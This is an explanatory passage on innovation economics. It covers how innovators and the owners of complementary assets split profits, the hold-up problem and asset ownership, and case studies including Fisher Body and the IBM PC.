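The result reverses if one firm holds the technology and two firms own equally good assets. Either owner would rather accept 11 than earn 10 from another use, so competition drives the payment down to 10 and the innovator keeps 90. If the assets have no other use, the payment can fall to nothing. The innovator would still earn only 20 without any such asset, but this no longer weakens its bargaining position, because it can deal with either owner.

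Brandenburger and Nalebuff give the example of the glass in a laptop's screen. Laptops would not exist without strong, light glass, so the added value of glass in general is enormous. But several firms make it, and the added value of any one firm's glass tends to be pennies. A firm whose glass broke less often could earn much more, because a broken screen makes the whole computer useless. If the laptop is worth $1,000 and the better glass reduces the chance of breakage by one percentage point, its added value is $10.

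An innovator may also need several assets, each with a single owner. Rasmusen notes that Nash's conditions extend to more than two parties. Each party then receives its outside option plus an equal share of the gain. Suppose earning the 100 requires two assets, each of which could earn 10 elsewhere, and the innovator could earn 20 alone. The gain is 60, so each of the three parties receives 20 of it, and the innovator ends up with 40, compared with 55 when it faced one such owner.

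Retail distribution was a scarce complementary asset in the early personal computer market. A great many makers of computers, printers, disk drives and software competed for space in a limited number of retail chains. Teece quotes an industry participant who said in 1986 that distribution was "where the profit and the power are".

### Generic assets in short supply

An asset's owner can also earn a great deal when the asset is scarce, even if no one depends on that particular asset. Suppose general-purpose machines normally rent for 10 but are now scarce. Some users who can earn 60 with a machine have one, and others are waiting. The innovator can earn 100 with a machine. Any owner can get 60 from the next user in the queue, and the innovator can rent a machine from any owner for slightly more than 60.

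The innovator's outside option is now 40 and the owner's is 60. These still add up to 100, so there is no gain to split, as in the ordinary generic case. Neither firm would lose by changing partners, and the owner's quasi-rent is zero because its next best customer would pay just as much. Yet the owner earns 60 instead of 10 because machines are scarce. This extra income disappears once other firms have added enough machines to bring the rent back down.

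Scarcity and dependence can occur together. If the innovator also needs one particular machine and would earn only 20 without it, while the owner's outside option is 60, the innovator gets 30 and the owner gets 70. Without the shortage, the owner would get 45.

An innovation can itself make complementary assets scarce. Winter calls this "the Hirshleifer case" because the inventor can bet on the price rise. For example, an innovator who rents machines for 10 before announcing the product saves 50 on each when the rent rises to 60. Winter notes that the innovator could in principle gain more than the innovation is worth to society. This is possible because some of the gain is only a transfer from people who sold too cheaply or now have to pay more.

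Real cases are often hard to classify as shortage or dependence. Ge's *Generic or Specialized?* (2019), a short case study of the iPhone's suppliers, describes Qualcomm as a generic supplier that became a bottleneck, the owner of a needed asset that is in short supply and hard to replace. Qualcomm's chips, which connect the phone to the mobile network, would work in other phones too, but its patents kept Apple from finding a substitute quickly or developing its own. By the switching test this was innovation-side dependence, so the label "generic" is misleading.

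Ge contrasts Qualcomm with GTAT, which agreed to supply sapphire screens to Apple on exclusive terms. GTAT had never made them on a large scale, only about half of its output was usable, and it filed for bankruptcy when Apple did not use its screens. One would expect this outcome for a supplier in the position of the shoe mould's owner, but GTAT's manufacturing problems could have ruined it on any terms. Ge also gives no profit figures for either supplier.

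### What imitation does to the innovator's position

The example of the two bidding innovators assumed that a second firm already had the technology. Whether it can get the technology depends on the appropriability regime. Winter explains how the regime and the complementary assets interact. He treats an innovation as a deal among several parties who might share its returns. Each has an outside option, which he calls its "opportunity return", and a party with a high opportunity return depends little on the others.

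In Winter's account, legal protection determines whether others can proceed without the innovator. If protection is tight, they cannot, which gives the innovator a veto. A veto does not entitle it to the whole gain, which is why the innovator in the table gets 55 rather than 90 when it needs one particular asset. If there is no protection, the innovator is one of several firms with something useful to contribute, and the others can proceed without it if it asks for too much. Winter thinks that an independent inventor with only a good idea and a weak patent has "grim" prospects. A firm that owns all the distribution channels may not need a patent.

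Most regimes are somewhere in between, and one can represent them by what it would cost the asset's owner to copy the innovation. In the earlier case of innovation-side dependence, the innovator gets 55. If copying costs 60, the owner could earn 100 − 60 = 40 without the innovator, instead of 10 from its other customers, and the innovator's share falls to 40. If copying costs 30, the owner could earn 70 without the innovator, whose share falls to 25. If copying costs less than 20, the owner does better by copying than by making a deal.

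These figures assume that the innovator could still earn 20 on its own while competing with the owner. If it could earn nothing, it would get only 15, given the copying cost of 30. EMI was in something like this position, because GE owned the sales and service network and could also build a scanner.

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel state that imitating an innovation generally costs 40% to 60% as much as creating it. An innovation that cost 50 to develop would cost 20 to 30 to copy. In the example above, the innovator would recover at most 25 of the 50 it spent, although the innovation is worth 100 when used with the asset.

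Patent protection is also uncertain. As Teece points out, rivals can invent around many patents cheaply, and owners may struggle to defend a patent's validity or prove infringement. Suppose both sides believe a court has a 40% chance of upholding the patent, and the innovator would get 55 if it won and 20 if it lost. The innovator's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 20 = 34, and the two sides might settle at about that figure.

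A strong patent also gives the innovator time. Teece argues that with ironclad protection an innovator can build or buy the assets it lacks without racing imitators. This improves its outside option. If it could eventually earn 60 with its own sales network, rather than 20 through the post, the equal split would give it 75 and the existing network's owner 25. Spending three years building a network is worth much less if imitators are selling the product in the meantime.

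An innovator can also reduce the need for a deal by using the innovation in its own production. Winter and Richard Nelson modelled industries with firms of different sizes and assumed that an innovator could apply a cheaper production method across its existing capacity. If the method saves $1 per unit, a firm that makes a million units gains $1 million without selling the idea, while a firm that makes ten thousand gains only $10,000. Winter considers this a basic advantage of scale in profiting from innovation. The advantage holds even without a patent, as long as the firm can keep the method secret or otherwise delay imitation.

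### Teece's matrix of innovator, imitator and asset owner

Teece combined these considerations in a matrix that covers only innovations needing specialised capabilities. Its players are innovators, imitators, and the owners of cospecialised assets, such as distributors. The rows show whether the holders of the technology are in a stronger or weaker position than the owners of the assets. The columns show whether the regime is tight or loose, with loose regimes split by whether the innovator or its imitators are better placed to obtain the assets. The outcomes assume that the innovator chooses the best strategy available.

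| | Tight regime | Loose regime, innovator better placed than imitators | Loose regime, innovator worse placed than imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of the technology stronger than asset owners | Innovator wins | Innovator should win | Innovator or imitators win; asset owners do not benefit |
| Asset owners stronger than holders of the technology | Innovator should win, but may have to share the profit with asset owners | Innovator should win, if it owns the assets | Innovator probably loses to imitators, asset owners or both |

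The left-hand column covers the examples with one holder of the technology. If there are many asset owners, the innovator gets 90 of the 100. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and could make a business of licensing them to oil companies without owning refineries. If there is only one asset owner, the innovator gets 55.

Teece thinks that firms can rarely lock up a complementary asset without government help, but that governments often provide it. A government may close its market to a foreign innovator, which then has to license its technology to local firms. The government may also stop those firms from bidding against each other. A dozen local firms that would each have accepted 10 can then bargain as a single owner would and get 45.

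At the bottom right, several parties hold the technology and a few powerful owners hold the assets, so the innovator can lose without making a mistake. Teece writes that if established firms have an airtight monopoly over specialised assets and the regime is loose, all the profit could conceivably go to them. This is the case where the bidding reaches 100. He considers such monopolies rare. More often, several firms own suitable assets, and an imitator that already has good access to them takes the market from the innovator.

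Teece's matrix covers only specialised assets, so he is not using that category to predict the winner. An asset's owner may be in the top or bottom row, depending on the owner's position relative to the holders of the technology. Teece's statement elsewhere that the owners of cospecialised assets are "clearly in an advantageous position relative to an innovator" is therefore too general. It is true of a distributor that several innovators need, but not of the owner of the chemical plant that costs 60 and earns 40.

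The matrix also leaves out customers, who can take most of the gain when imitation is easy and nobody controls a scarce asset. In the 1960s Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam, and many small firms with lower costs soon copied it. If two firms have the same technology and can each rent what they need for 10, neither has to pay an owner more, but they will undercut each other until the product's price barely covers its cost, and the 100 will go to the buyers.

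Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel sort outcomes by whether protection against imitation is weak or strong and whether the complementary assets are generic or specialised. With weak protection and generic assets, as with simple toys, consumers capture most of the value. With strong protection and generic assets, the innovator captures most of it, as with semiconductor firms that design chips and pay outside factories to make them. If the assets are specialised and protection is weak, the asset owners take the largest share. If the assets are specialised and protection is strong, the innovator and the asset owners divide the value, as biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies do.

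This grid is easier to use than Teece's, but it merges every kind of specialised asset, which implies that a petrochemical licensor would share the value with the owner of the dependent plant. The equal-split rule gives the innovator 95 under that kind of dependence.

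## When to contract for an asset and when to own it

An innovator that lacks a complementary asset can contract with somebody who has one, or it can build or buy its own. Contracting costs less at the start and leaves part of the risk with the partner. With a generic asset such as the shoe factory, the innovator seldom has a reason to do anything else, because it can easily switch to another supplier.

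When an asset is specialised or cospecialised, a contract can expose at least one party to hold-up after that party has invested. Common ownership is one way to prevent this.

### Hold-up and under-investment

Suppose an owner can rent out a general-purpose asset for 10, and an innovator promises to pay the same if the owner tailors the asset to a new product. After the tailoring nobody else wants the asset, so the innovator can find a pretext for paying less. In the bargaining table, an owner in this position ended up with 5. An owner that foresees this refuses to tailor the asset, because it would be giving up 10 to get 5.

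The refusal hurts the innovator too, because every other owner has the same reason to refuse. The innovator could solve the problem by paying 5 in advance. Together with the 5 the owner gets after the tailoring, that adds up to the normal rental. But the owner might take the advance and do the work badly.

Economists generally use "hold-up problem" to mean the investment that nobody makes because of this fear, according to *The holdup game* (2020). The same fear can stop a firm from improving an asset that already exists. Suppose the owner could spend 6 on an improvement that adds 10 to what the two firms earn together, but nothing to what the asset could earn elsewhere. If they split the extra 10 equally, the owner receives 5 and loses 1, so it leaves the asset as it is and the firms miss a joint gain of 4. They could agree in advance for the innovator to pay 2 towards the cost, but only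 if they can describe the improvement precisely enough for a court to judge whether the owner has made it.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the printer will still accept, losing nearly $2,000 a day. The press's whole quasi-rent is $3,000 a day, which is the $4,000 it earns after running costs minus the $1,000 it would be worth if moved elsewhere. The first publisher could take all of this if the other publisher's offer didn't limit it to $2,000.

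The printer may also be able to hold up the publisher, for example by inventing breakdowns, if no other printer is available at short notice. Klein and colleagues use this to explain who owned presses in the 1970s. Newspaper publishers generally owned theirs because they needed a press nearby and could not wait. Book publishers planned further ahead and could use a printer anywhere in the country, so they generally did not own presses. Magazine publishers were somewhere in between. They too seldom owned presses, but Klein and colleagues would expect them to sign long contracts with their printers.

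### Who should own the asset?

Klein and colleagues conclude that, in general, the larger the quasi-rent one side could take, the more likely a single firm is to own both assets. This depends on what they call a crucial assumption, that as assets become more specialised, the cost of writing and enforcing contracts rises faster than the cost of running a larger firm. They think this is reasonable but do not measure it.

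Oliver Williamson argued that contracts are risky because some people will pursue their own interest "with guile". An asset can become tied to one partner through its location or design, the skills of its workers, or capacity that a supplier adds for a single customer. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, later objected that a hold-up requires no deceit. It can happen whenever conditions change in a way the contract does not cover and one side gains more by exploiting the gap than it loses in reputation.

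Klein and colleagues argue that ownership helps because a firm can dismiss an employee who neglects a machine, whereas proving that an independent owner neglected it may take an expensive lawsuit. A supplier who sells its plant and stays on as manager is as self-interested as before, but the firm can now dismiss them. Klein and colleagues admit that this argument fails if the employee is the only person who knows how to look after the machine.

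Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a more exact answer, the property-rights theory, in 1986, and Hart and Moore developed it further in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. In this theory, a firm consists of the assets its owners control. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, including who may use the asset after a dispute. Ownership therefore gives the owner a better alternative if the deal fails, which makes the owner more willing to invest and the other side less willing.

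Suppose an operator runs a plant that makes an innovator's product. The operator can learn to run the plant better for this product, at a cost of 6, which adds 10 to their joint earnings. The innovator can adapt the design to the plant, at a cost of 12, which adds 20. Neither will invest if it keeps only half of what it adds. But if the two fall out, whoever owns the plant can use it with someone else and still get, say, 60% of the value of its own investment. The owner therefore keeps that 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80% in all.

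| Owner of the plant | Operator's training (costs 6, adds 10) | Innovator's redesign (costs 12, adds 20) | Net gain for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator would get 8, so invests | Innovator would get 10, so does not | 4 |
| Innovator | Operator would get 5, so does not | Innovator would get 16, so invests | 8 |

The innovator's investment matters more here, so the innovator should own the plant. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) summarise the rule that assets should go to the people who make the most important investments in the relationship or whose skills are indispensable. They add that the theory suits owner-managed firms better than large companies, because the chief executives of two merging corporations often own little of either company before or after the merger.

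Under the theory, there is a good case for common ownership when two assets are cospecialised and worthless apart. Someone who owns only one of them must deal with the other owner to get any value from it. Giving both assets to one side therefore strengthens that side's incentive to invest without weakening the other's.

CT scanners needed GE's sales and service network, but GE also used it to sell X-ray machines. If a scanner company had owned the network, the people selling X-ray equipment would have had less reason to develop it, so an innovator in that position usually does better with a contract or a smaller network of its own.

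When the asset depends on the innovation, the innovator can buy just the tailored part of it. The shoe designer, for example, can own the mould for the sole and lend it to the factory. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) recalls American businessmen telling him in 1932 that customers sometimes bought specialised equipment and kept it in the supplier's plant.

### Teece's decision chart

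Hold-up is only one of the dangers that Teece considers. He is at least as concerned about imitators who get hold of the necessary assets before the innovator does. His advice takes the form of a chart in which the innovator answers a series of questions:

1. Does the innovation need complementary assets? If not, the innovator should start selling at once.
2. Are the assets specialised or cospecialised? If they are generic, it should contract for them, since other suppliers are available.
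3. Is protection against imitation weak? If it is tight, the innovator should contract, because imitators cannot use the assets to take its market.
4. Is the asset critical to success? If not, ownership isn't worth the expense.
5. Does the innovator have enough cash? If not, it should contract, though Teece says that a minority stake may also be sensible.
6. Are imitators better placed to obtain the asset? If they are, it should contract, because there is no point in building something that they can build faster and more cheaply.

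Innovators should own the asset only if they pass all of these tests. EMI would have failed the test about imitators because GE already had a sales and service network. According to the chart, EMI should therefore have used a contract, which fits Teece's view that it should have looked for a partner.

Contracting is the best option left in such a case, but it is still risky. Teece warns that a partner may learn the technology and become a competitor, as EMI's licensee Toshiba began to do. In his view, an innovator that contracts for a critical capability it should have built may find that it has "nurtured an imitator". Building a capability when a contract would have been the better choice ties up a lot of money for little benefit.

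The third question is harder to defend. A patent stops other firms from copying the product, but it does not stop the only suitable distributor from demanding 45 instead of 10. Elsewhere in the same text, Teece says that even an innovator with ironclad protection may find it prudent to acquire specialised assets, because a breakdown in the relationship could make one side's investment worthless. The chart leaves out this reason for owning and includes only the danger of imitation.

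The question about specialised assets also doesn't distinguish between an innovation that depends on the asset and an asset that depends on the innovation. The question about critical assets partly makes up for this, since an asset that the innovator can replace cheaply, like the shoe mould, isn't critical. But the chart covers only the innovator's decision, and the mould's owner also has to decide whether to invest.

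### The cost of building a second network

Ceccagnoli and Hicks (2013), in *Complementary Assets and the Choice of Organizational Governance*, quote Joshua Gans and Scott Stern's argument for cooperation. A start-up that competes with established firms has to pay for its own version of assets they already have. If it cooperates with one of them, the two avoid this duplication and can share the saving.

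Suppose an innovation earns 100 with a sales network, and a new network costs 40. An innovator that builds its own network keeps 60. An established firm could sell the product through its existing network, but would give up 10 from other customers. Cooperation saves 30, so under the equal-split rule the innovator gets 75 and the established firm gets 25.

If a new network costs 70, the innovator earns only 30 by building it alone, and cooperation saves 60. With cooperation, the innovator gets 60 and the established firm gets 40. The innovator is worse off than when networks were cheap, but cooperating now adds 30 to its earnings instead of 15. Gans and Stern's argument therefore implies that the more specialised and expensive an asset is, the less inclined an innovator should be to build it.

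Hold-up theory implies the opposite, because specialised assets also make contracts riskier. An innovator will cooperate only if the saving exceeds the cost of reaching and policing a deal, including the risk of imitation, and both the saving and the cost grow as the assets become more specialised. Ceccagnoli and Hicks therefore call the effect of complementary assets on a firm's boundaries "ambiguous, in principle", even in Teece's framework. They add that firms, especially small entrepreneurial ones, rarely meet all the conditions for ownership in his chart.

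An innovator can also sell itself to the established firm. This avoids the need for a second network and puts the technology and the assets under one owner. Ceccagnoli and Hicks expect a sale to be most attractive when the assets are cospecialised. The bargaining problem remains, however, because the buyer knows what the innovator could earn alone, so in the second example the price would still be about 60.

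### Protecting a contract without buying the asset

Most firms rely on the prospect of future business to keep their partners honest. Klein and colleagues explain that this works if the future profits from the relationship are worth more today than the gain from cheating once. Suppose a partner could gain 30 by cheating, and honest dealing earns it 5 a year more than it could get elsewhere. If the interest rate is 10% and the partner expects the relationship to continue indefinitely, those future profits are worth 50 today, so it does better by staying honest. If it expects the relationship to last only four more years, they are worth about 16, and it gains more by cheating. This protection can work for any category of asset, but it is weakest for a start-up with one product and an uncertain future.

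Courts can help, but they are slow. After Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the resulting lawsuits went nearly three years without a judgment. The customers who settled accepted much less than Westinghouse had promised them.

**Purchase commitments.** Apple wanted to use parts of Canon's copiers in the LaserWriter printer it was developing. Teece reports that Canon joined the project only after Apple had contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines and cases. A promise like this suits asset-side dependence because the supplier needs protection. A guaranteed payment of 10 raises the owner's outside option above zero, so it can afford to tailor its asset.

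The promise also moves the risk of failure to the innovator, which has to pay even if nobody buys the product. The promise is therefore worth little if the innovator might go bankrupt. Apple's promise protected only Canon. Apple did not have the technology to make the printer alone, so it still depended on Canon to deliver. If an asset is cospecialised, the supplier needs to make a commitment too.

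IBM bought a 12% stake in Intel in 1982, a year after launching a personal computer that used an Intel microprocessor. Intel could sell its chips to other computer makers, so the relationship was closer to innovation-side dependence. A minority stake suits such cases because buying the whole supplier would mean paying for a lot of business the innovator doesn't need. Teece thought IBM was unlikely to buy the rest of Intel because both companies recognised that their cultures were incompatible.

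A small stake gives little protection against a price increase. If Intel had charged IBM an extra $100, IBM's 12% stake in Intel would have given it only a $12 share of the additional profit. But a small stake can let two firms find out whether they work well together before one buys the other. IBM bought 15% of Rolm, which made business communications systems, in 1983 and the rest in 1984. According to Teece, it did so because computer and telecommunications companies had to agree on technical standards and then invest in equipment that worked only with those standards.

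Petrochemical companies can enforce patents on their production processes fairly easily, and many firms are able to build plants. A company with a new process can therefore license it and let others build the plants, as Union Carbide was beginning to do in the 1980s. The plants depend on the licensor for their catalyst, and the licensor can make licensees agree not to analyse it. Licensing suits cases like this, where the asset depends on the innovation and the innovation is tightly protected. The licensee carries most of the risk of hold-up, but a licensor that exploited one licensee would find it harder to sell the next licence.

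### General Motors and Fisher Body

Fisher Body and General Motors (GM) combined several of these protections, and economists still disagree about whether they worked. In 1919 Fisher, the largest American maker of car bodies, needed to expand greatly to supply GM, and it would have lost heavily if GM had then switched suppliers. GM therefore agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies (those with a fixed roof and windows) from Fisher for ten years. To protect GM, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and capped it at what Fisher charged other customers for similar bodies.

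Klein and colleagues made this case famous. In their account, demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either company had expected. GM thought Fisher's price was now too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. By 1924 GM found the relationship "intolerable", and in 1926 it took over Fisher.

Langlois (2018) recounts in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* that at least five papers attacked this account. In one of them, Coase concluded that there had been no hold-up. GM had bought 60% of Fisher's shares in 1919, so in 1926 it was only buying the remaining 40%, though for five years it could not use its majority to outvote the Fisher brothers. Coase also listed the body plants that Fisher built from 1922 to 1925, nearly all of which were close to GM assembly plants. He thought it "ludicrous" that the brothers would have cheated GM while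 holding senior positions there. Fred Fisher joined GM's board in 1921, and Lawrence Fisher became head of its Cadillac division in 1925.

Klein accepted that Fisher had built the plants near GM's, but argued that GM had to pay to get them. In his revised account, Fisher resisted in 1922 until GM agreed to provide half of the additional capital, while the price formula stayed the same. The formula's 17.6% markup was meant to give Fisher a normal return on its capital. If a plant needed capital of 100 and cost 100 a year to run, the formula would give Fisher 17.6 a year. That is a return of 17.6% if Fisher had paid for the whole plant, but 35.2% if it had paid for half. The contract protected Fisher by committing GM to buy from it, so GM could not threaten to buy elsewhere when Fisher resisted.

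Both sides agree that GM helped pay for plants, but Coase regards this as ordinary business, since customers often paid for equipment that served only them. He also found that Fred Fisher had suggested building the plants on GM's land and leasing them to Fisher Body. GM's 60% stake in Fisher is another reason to doubt that the hold-up was very costly, since roughly 60 cents of the extra profit from every dollar GM overpaid belonged to GM.

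Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time of the takeover, later testified that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in the new plants and that this "handicapped us considerably". His testimony is good evidence that Fisher was reluctant to invest in plants for a single customer, as the theory of under-investment predicts, but it does not show that GM bought Fisher for this reason.

Klein finds clear waste only in 1925 and 1926, when Fisher kept supplying Buick, a GM brand, from Detroit although a plant in Flint would have been more efficient. He thinks this dispute lasted because GM was also negotiating for the remaining Fisher shares and refused to pay for profits that Fisher had gained through the hold-up. Coase's simpler explanation is that Fisher had other customers and could supply them more cheaply from Detroit.

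Other researchers emphasise the Fisher brothers. In *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, Freeland (2000) argues that GM first invested in Fisher to gain access to the brothers' skills, and bought the rest largely because it feared that they would leave. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) describe a relationship of trust before the merger. If Freeland is right, GM most needed the brothers' skills, which it could not buy, and it could only give the brothers good reasons to stay.

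Victor Goldberg has argued that the 1919 contract was not legally enforceable because Fisher had not really promised anything in return. *GM-Fisher* (2008) reports Klein's answer that both companies believed the contract was binding and acted accordingly.

Coase contrasts Fisher Body with A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames. GM was its main customer, and much of its highly automated equipment was useful only for GM's cars. The two companies worked together for decades without merging. Coase concludes that contracts can normally deal with specialised assets. Klein agrees that contracts and reputations usually prevent hold-ups, but he thinks an unexpected change can still make them fail, as he believes happened at Fisher Body.

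## How an asset moves from one category to another

In Klein's account of Fisher Body, a contract that suited both firms in 1919 broke down because demand for closed cars grew faster than either had expected. Dependence can shift similarly, so an asset that was generic when a firm signed a contract may be cospecialised a few years later. In his 2018 article, Teece admitted that "time was ignored" in his original treatment, and that different assets could earn the profit at different times. For example, a new generation of mobile network may raise the profits of firms that supply video, while the network operators pay for the new equipment.

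### Scale and specialised equipment

Before an industry settles on a dominant design, firms have good reason to use general-purpose equipment. Suppose this equipment makes a product for 6 a unit, and a special machine costing 1,000 would reduce that to 2. A firm selling 100 units would save only 400, so it would not buy the machine. A firm selling 1,000 units would save 4,000 if it kept making the same design. If the machine is worthless when the design fails, buying it pays on average only if the design has more than a one-in-four chance of surviving. A dominant design brings higher sales and is more likely to survive, which is why Teece expects "islands of specialized capital" to appear after it emerges.

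At first only the machine is dependent, because it has no other use, while the product can still be made on general-purpose equipment for 6 a unit. This changes when competitors buy similar machines and the product's price falls. Spread over 1,000 units, the machine adds 1 to the cost of each, so its owner can make the product for 3 a unit. At a price of 4 the owner still makes a profit, while a firm with general-purpose equipment loses 2 on every unit. The product now depends on a special machine too, so the two are cospecialised unless enough of these machines exist for a firm to hire another easily.

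In mature industries, a newcomer often can't hire the complementary assets it needs because established firms have taken control of them. Teece expects these newcomers to start by forming an alliance with an established firm, and he uses this to explain the surge of partnerships among computer and telecommunications companies in the 1980s.

Weak patent protection can help make an asset cospecialised. In 1948 Merck received a patent on the antibiotic streptomycin, but a rival could sometimes make a small change to a drug's molecule and sell a similar drug legally. In response, American drug companies stopped licensing and built sales forces to visit doctors. Teece identifies marketing as the cospecialised asset in that industry, although the companies had needed it much less when they could rely on patents and licences.

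Teece expects firms to keep using general-purpose equipment in industries where customers want many different versions of a product and volumes stay small.

### Open and proprietary interfaces

An interface is the technical rules that let two products work together, such as the shape of a plug and the signals it carries. Suppose a computer maker keeps its interface private, and a printer maker spends 30 adapting a printer to it. If the two stop working together, the printer maker must spend another 30 to adapt its printer to a different computer, and the computer maker must wait for another firm to develop a compatible printer. If all computer makers use one published interface, the same printer works with every computer, and either side can change partners at almost no cost.

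A standard can turn a cospecialised pair of products into two generic ones. A proprietary interface has the opposite effect, as when Nestlé put coffee into capsules that fitted only Nespresso machines. Gary Pisano and Teece argued in 2007 that managers too often treat such matters as beyond their control. Firms can put information into the public domain, help shape standards, and promote modular products, whose parts different companies can design separately. They also argued that even small firms can play an important role in this.

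However, publishing an interface makes firms on both sides of it easier to replace. The computer maker in the example can choose among printers, but its customers can also use their printers with another computer.

### The IBM PC

IBM gave Philip Estridge's team in Boca Raton, Florida, one year to develop its Personal Computer, which left the team little choice but to use existing technology. The team bought a new 16-bit processor, the 8088, from Intel, and Microsoft adapted an operating system for the machine. Most of the other parts came off the shelf from outside vendors. IBM did write the BIOS, a small program stored on a chip that connects the operating system to the hardware, but Teece calls it relatively straightforward to program.

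IBM could have used its own patented hardware and copyrighted software. Teece points out that this would have made the complementary products cospecialised, so IBM would have had to quickly develop printers, add-on cards and a library of programs itself. It published the technical information instead. IBM estimated that, two years after the launch, buyers could choose from at least 3,000 add-ons and programs. IBM neither owned the firms that made these products nor needed contracts with them.

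Outside developers took a risk because their programs were at first partly cospecialised to IBM's machine. Canon had wanted a purchase commitment from Apple before taking a similar risk, but for these developers IBM's reputation took the place of such a commitment. They could expect IBM to market and service the PC well and to get it into shops. They also expected other manufacturers to copy it, so they would not have to depend on IBM alone.

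According to *Opening the Beige Box* (2009), a set of lecture slides on the PC's history, rival manufacturers copied the IBM PC by reverse-engineering its BIOS and ordering other components to IBM's specifications, sometimes from IBM's own suppliers. Buyers often tested a copy by running Microsoft Flight Simulator or the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. Both programs used undocumented hardware features to run faster, so they worked only on a machine that matched IBM's almost exactly.

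In the 1980s Teece still judged the PC a "fabulous commercial success". He acknowledged that copies had slowed IBM's growth and that IBM no longer dominated the market overwhelmingly, perhaps because it charged high prices and improved its machines slowly. But he thought IBM's return on the investment "must surely have been attractive".

He was probably right about the return up to that point. But IBM's position was getting weaker while its two main suppliers were getting stronger. When IBM chose Intel and Microsoft, other firms also sold processors and operating systems. Every program that developers then wrote for the PC made either component harder to replace. Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to other computer makers, and Intel could sell them its chips.

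An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a PC is worth 100 to a buyer. The processor and the operating system cost their suppliers 10 each, and the rest of the machine costs 30. While IBM has the only PC that buyers trust and can choose among suppliers, it pays 10 for each of the two components and can earn up to 50. Once many firms make equally good PCs, they undercut each other until they barely cover their costs. If only one processor and one operating system will run the buyers' programs, those two suppliers can then take the 50 between them, even if the machine itself has not changed.

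Baldwin states in *Capturing value by controlling bottlenecks in open platform systems* that, as a general rule, the owners of components that are both essential and unique divide the surplus. The BIOS remained essential after rivals copied it, but it was no longer unique. In 2018 Teece cited Intel and Microsoft as firms that had come to dominate the supply of inputs to the PC industry. He added that this did not harm consumers, because competition among PC makers drove down the price of the finished machine. Buyers therefore received some of the profit that IBM lost.

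IBM tried to reverse course with its PS/2 line, launched in 1987. The new machines dropped many existing standards, including the slots for add-on cards, and IBM demanded licence fees from firms that wanted to use its designs. The lecture slides call this a "fiasco". By then, buyers who wanted to keep using their add-on cards could choose another manufacturer. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

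The open design may not have been the only cause. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, in *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, emphasise conflict inside IBM. The PC unit did well while free-standing, but it shared assets such as the company's reputation with the older computer business. As their interests diverged, IBM gave the older business control of the PC unit, which crippled it. On this account, IBM's name, which Teece had called perhaps its greatest cospecialised asset, became a reason for the rest of the company to interfere.

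A closed PC might not have earned IBM more, either. *How open is open enough* (2003), an article on computer platforms, explains that a platform's owner has to keep some of its benefits to recover the cost of developing it, but has to share some to get anyone to adopt it. In Winter's terms, keeping 5% of a benefit of 1,000 is better than keeping 40% of a benefit of 100. According to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the machine's launch, only remnants of the rival designs survived by the end of the 1980s, such as ageing Apple IIs in schools and Macintoshes in design studios. IBM's more obvious mistake was to open the machine without keeping any important part that rivals could not copy or buy.

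### Keeping one's own segment scarce

Jacobides (2016) uses "industry architecture" for the way an industry divides its work and its profit, or "who does what" and "who takes what". Jacobides coined the term with Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier in a 2006 article that revised Teece's advice about owning complementary assets.

Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006) distinguish two properties that the word "cospecialised" combines. Complementarity is how much more two assets are worth together than apart, and mobility is how easily either side can find a different partner. A firm does best when its product is highly complementary with a neighbouring segment of the industry, the firms in that segment are easy to replace, and its own segment is hard to enter. They call this an "architectural advantage", which lets a firm capture a large share of the value without owning the complement.

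In the earlier bargaining example, an innovator kept 55 of the 100 when it needed one particular asset, and 90 when two owners competed to supply it. An innovator that can encourage new suppliers therefore gains 35, minus any cost of encouraging them, without buying the asset. By contrast, under Teece's decision chart, an innovator with a poorly protected product would often own the asset.

Microsoft had an advantage of this kind in PCs. An operating system is useless without a computer, so complementarity was high, but any one computer maker was easy to replace. IBM had created most of that advantage by publishing its design. Google later deliberately sought a similar advantage. It gives phone makers the Android operating system for free and, as Teece notes, earns its money from search advertising.

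The strategy fails if the firm's own segment becomes easy to enter, as IBM's did. Baldwin (2022) suggests ways to hold a scarce position in an open system. A firm can control the published instructions that other products need to work together, or deal with a step that limits the pace of the whole process. These positions last only while others can't copy the instructions or find a way round the slow step.

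### Technologies that replace the asset

A new technology can also make an old complementary asset useless. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018), in *Discontinuities, competition, and cooperation*, call this a complementary-asset discontinuity. New ways of manufacturing, distributing or selling a product become so much better for their price that no improvement to the old assets can match them. The firm's core knowledge of how to create the product keeps its value.

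Their argument starts with two questions about established firms. Does the new technology still need their core knowledge, and does it still need their complementary assets? The answers suggest who will cooperate with whom:

| | Complementary assets still needed | Complementary assets no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Core knowledge still needed** | Established firms mostly compete with each other as before | Established firms cooperate with each other |
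| **Core knowledge no longer needed** | Established firms form alliances with newcomers if protection against imitation is strong, and buy them if it is weak | Newcomers compete to displace established firms |

Drug companies are the standard example of established firms that ally with newcomers. Biotechnology made much of their chemical knowledge obsolete, but biotechnology start-ups still needed the drug companies' sales forces and regulatory expertise. When established firms already know how to make the new product but lack a way to deliver it, they have more to gain from working with each other. American television networks, for instance, jointly created the streaming service Hulu.

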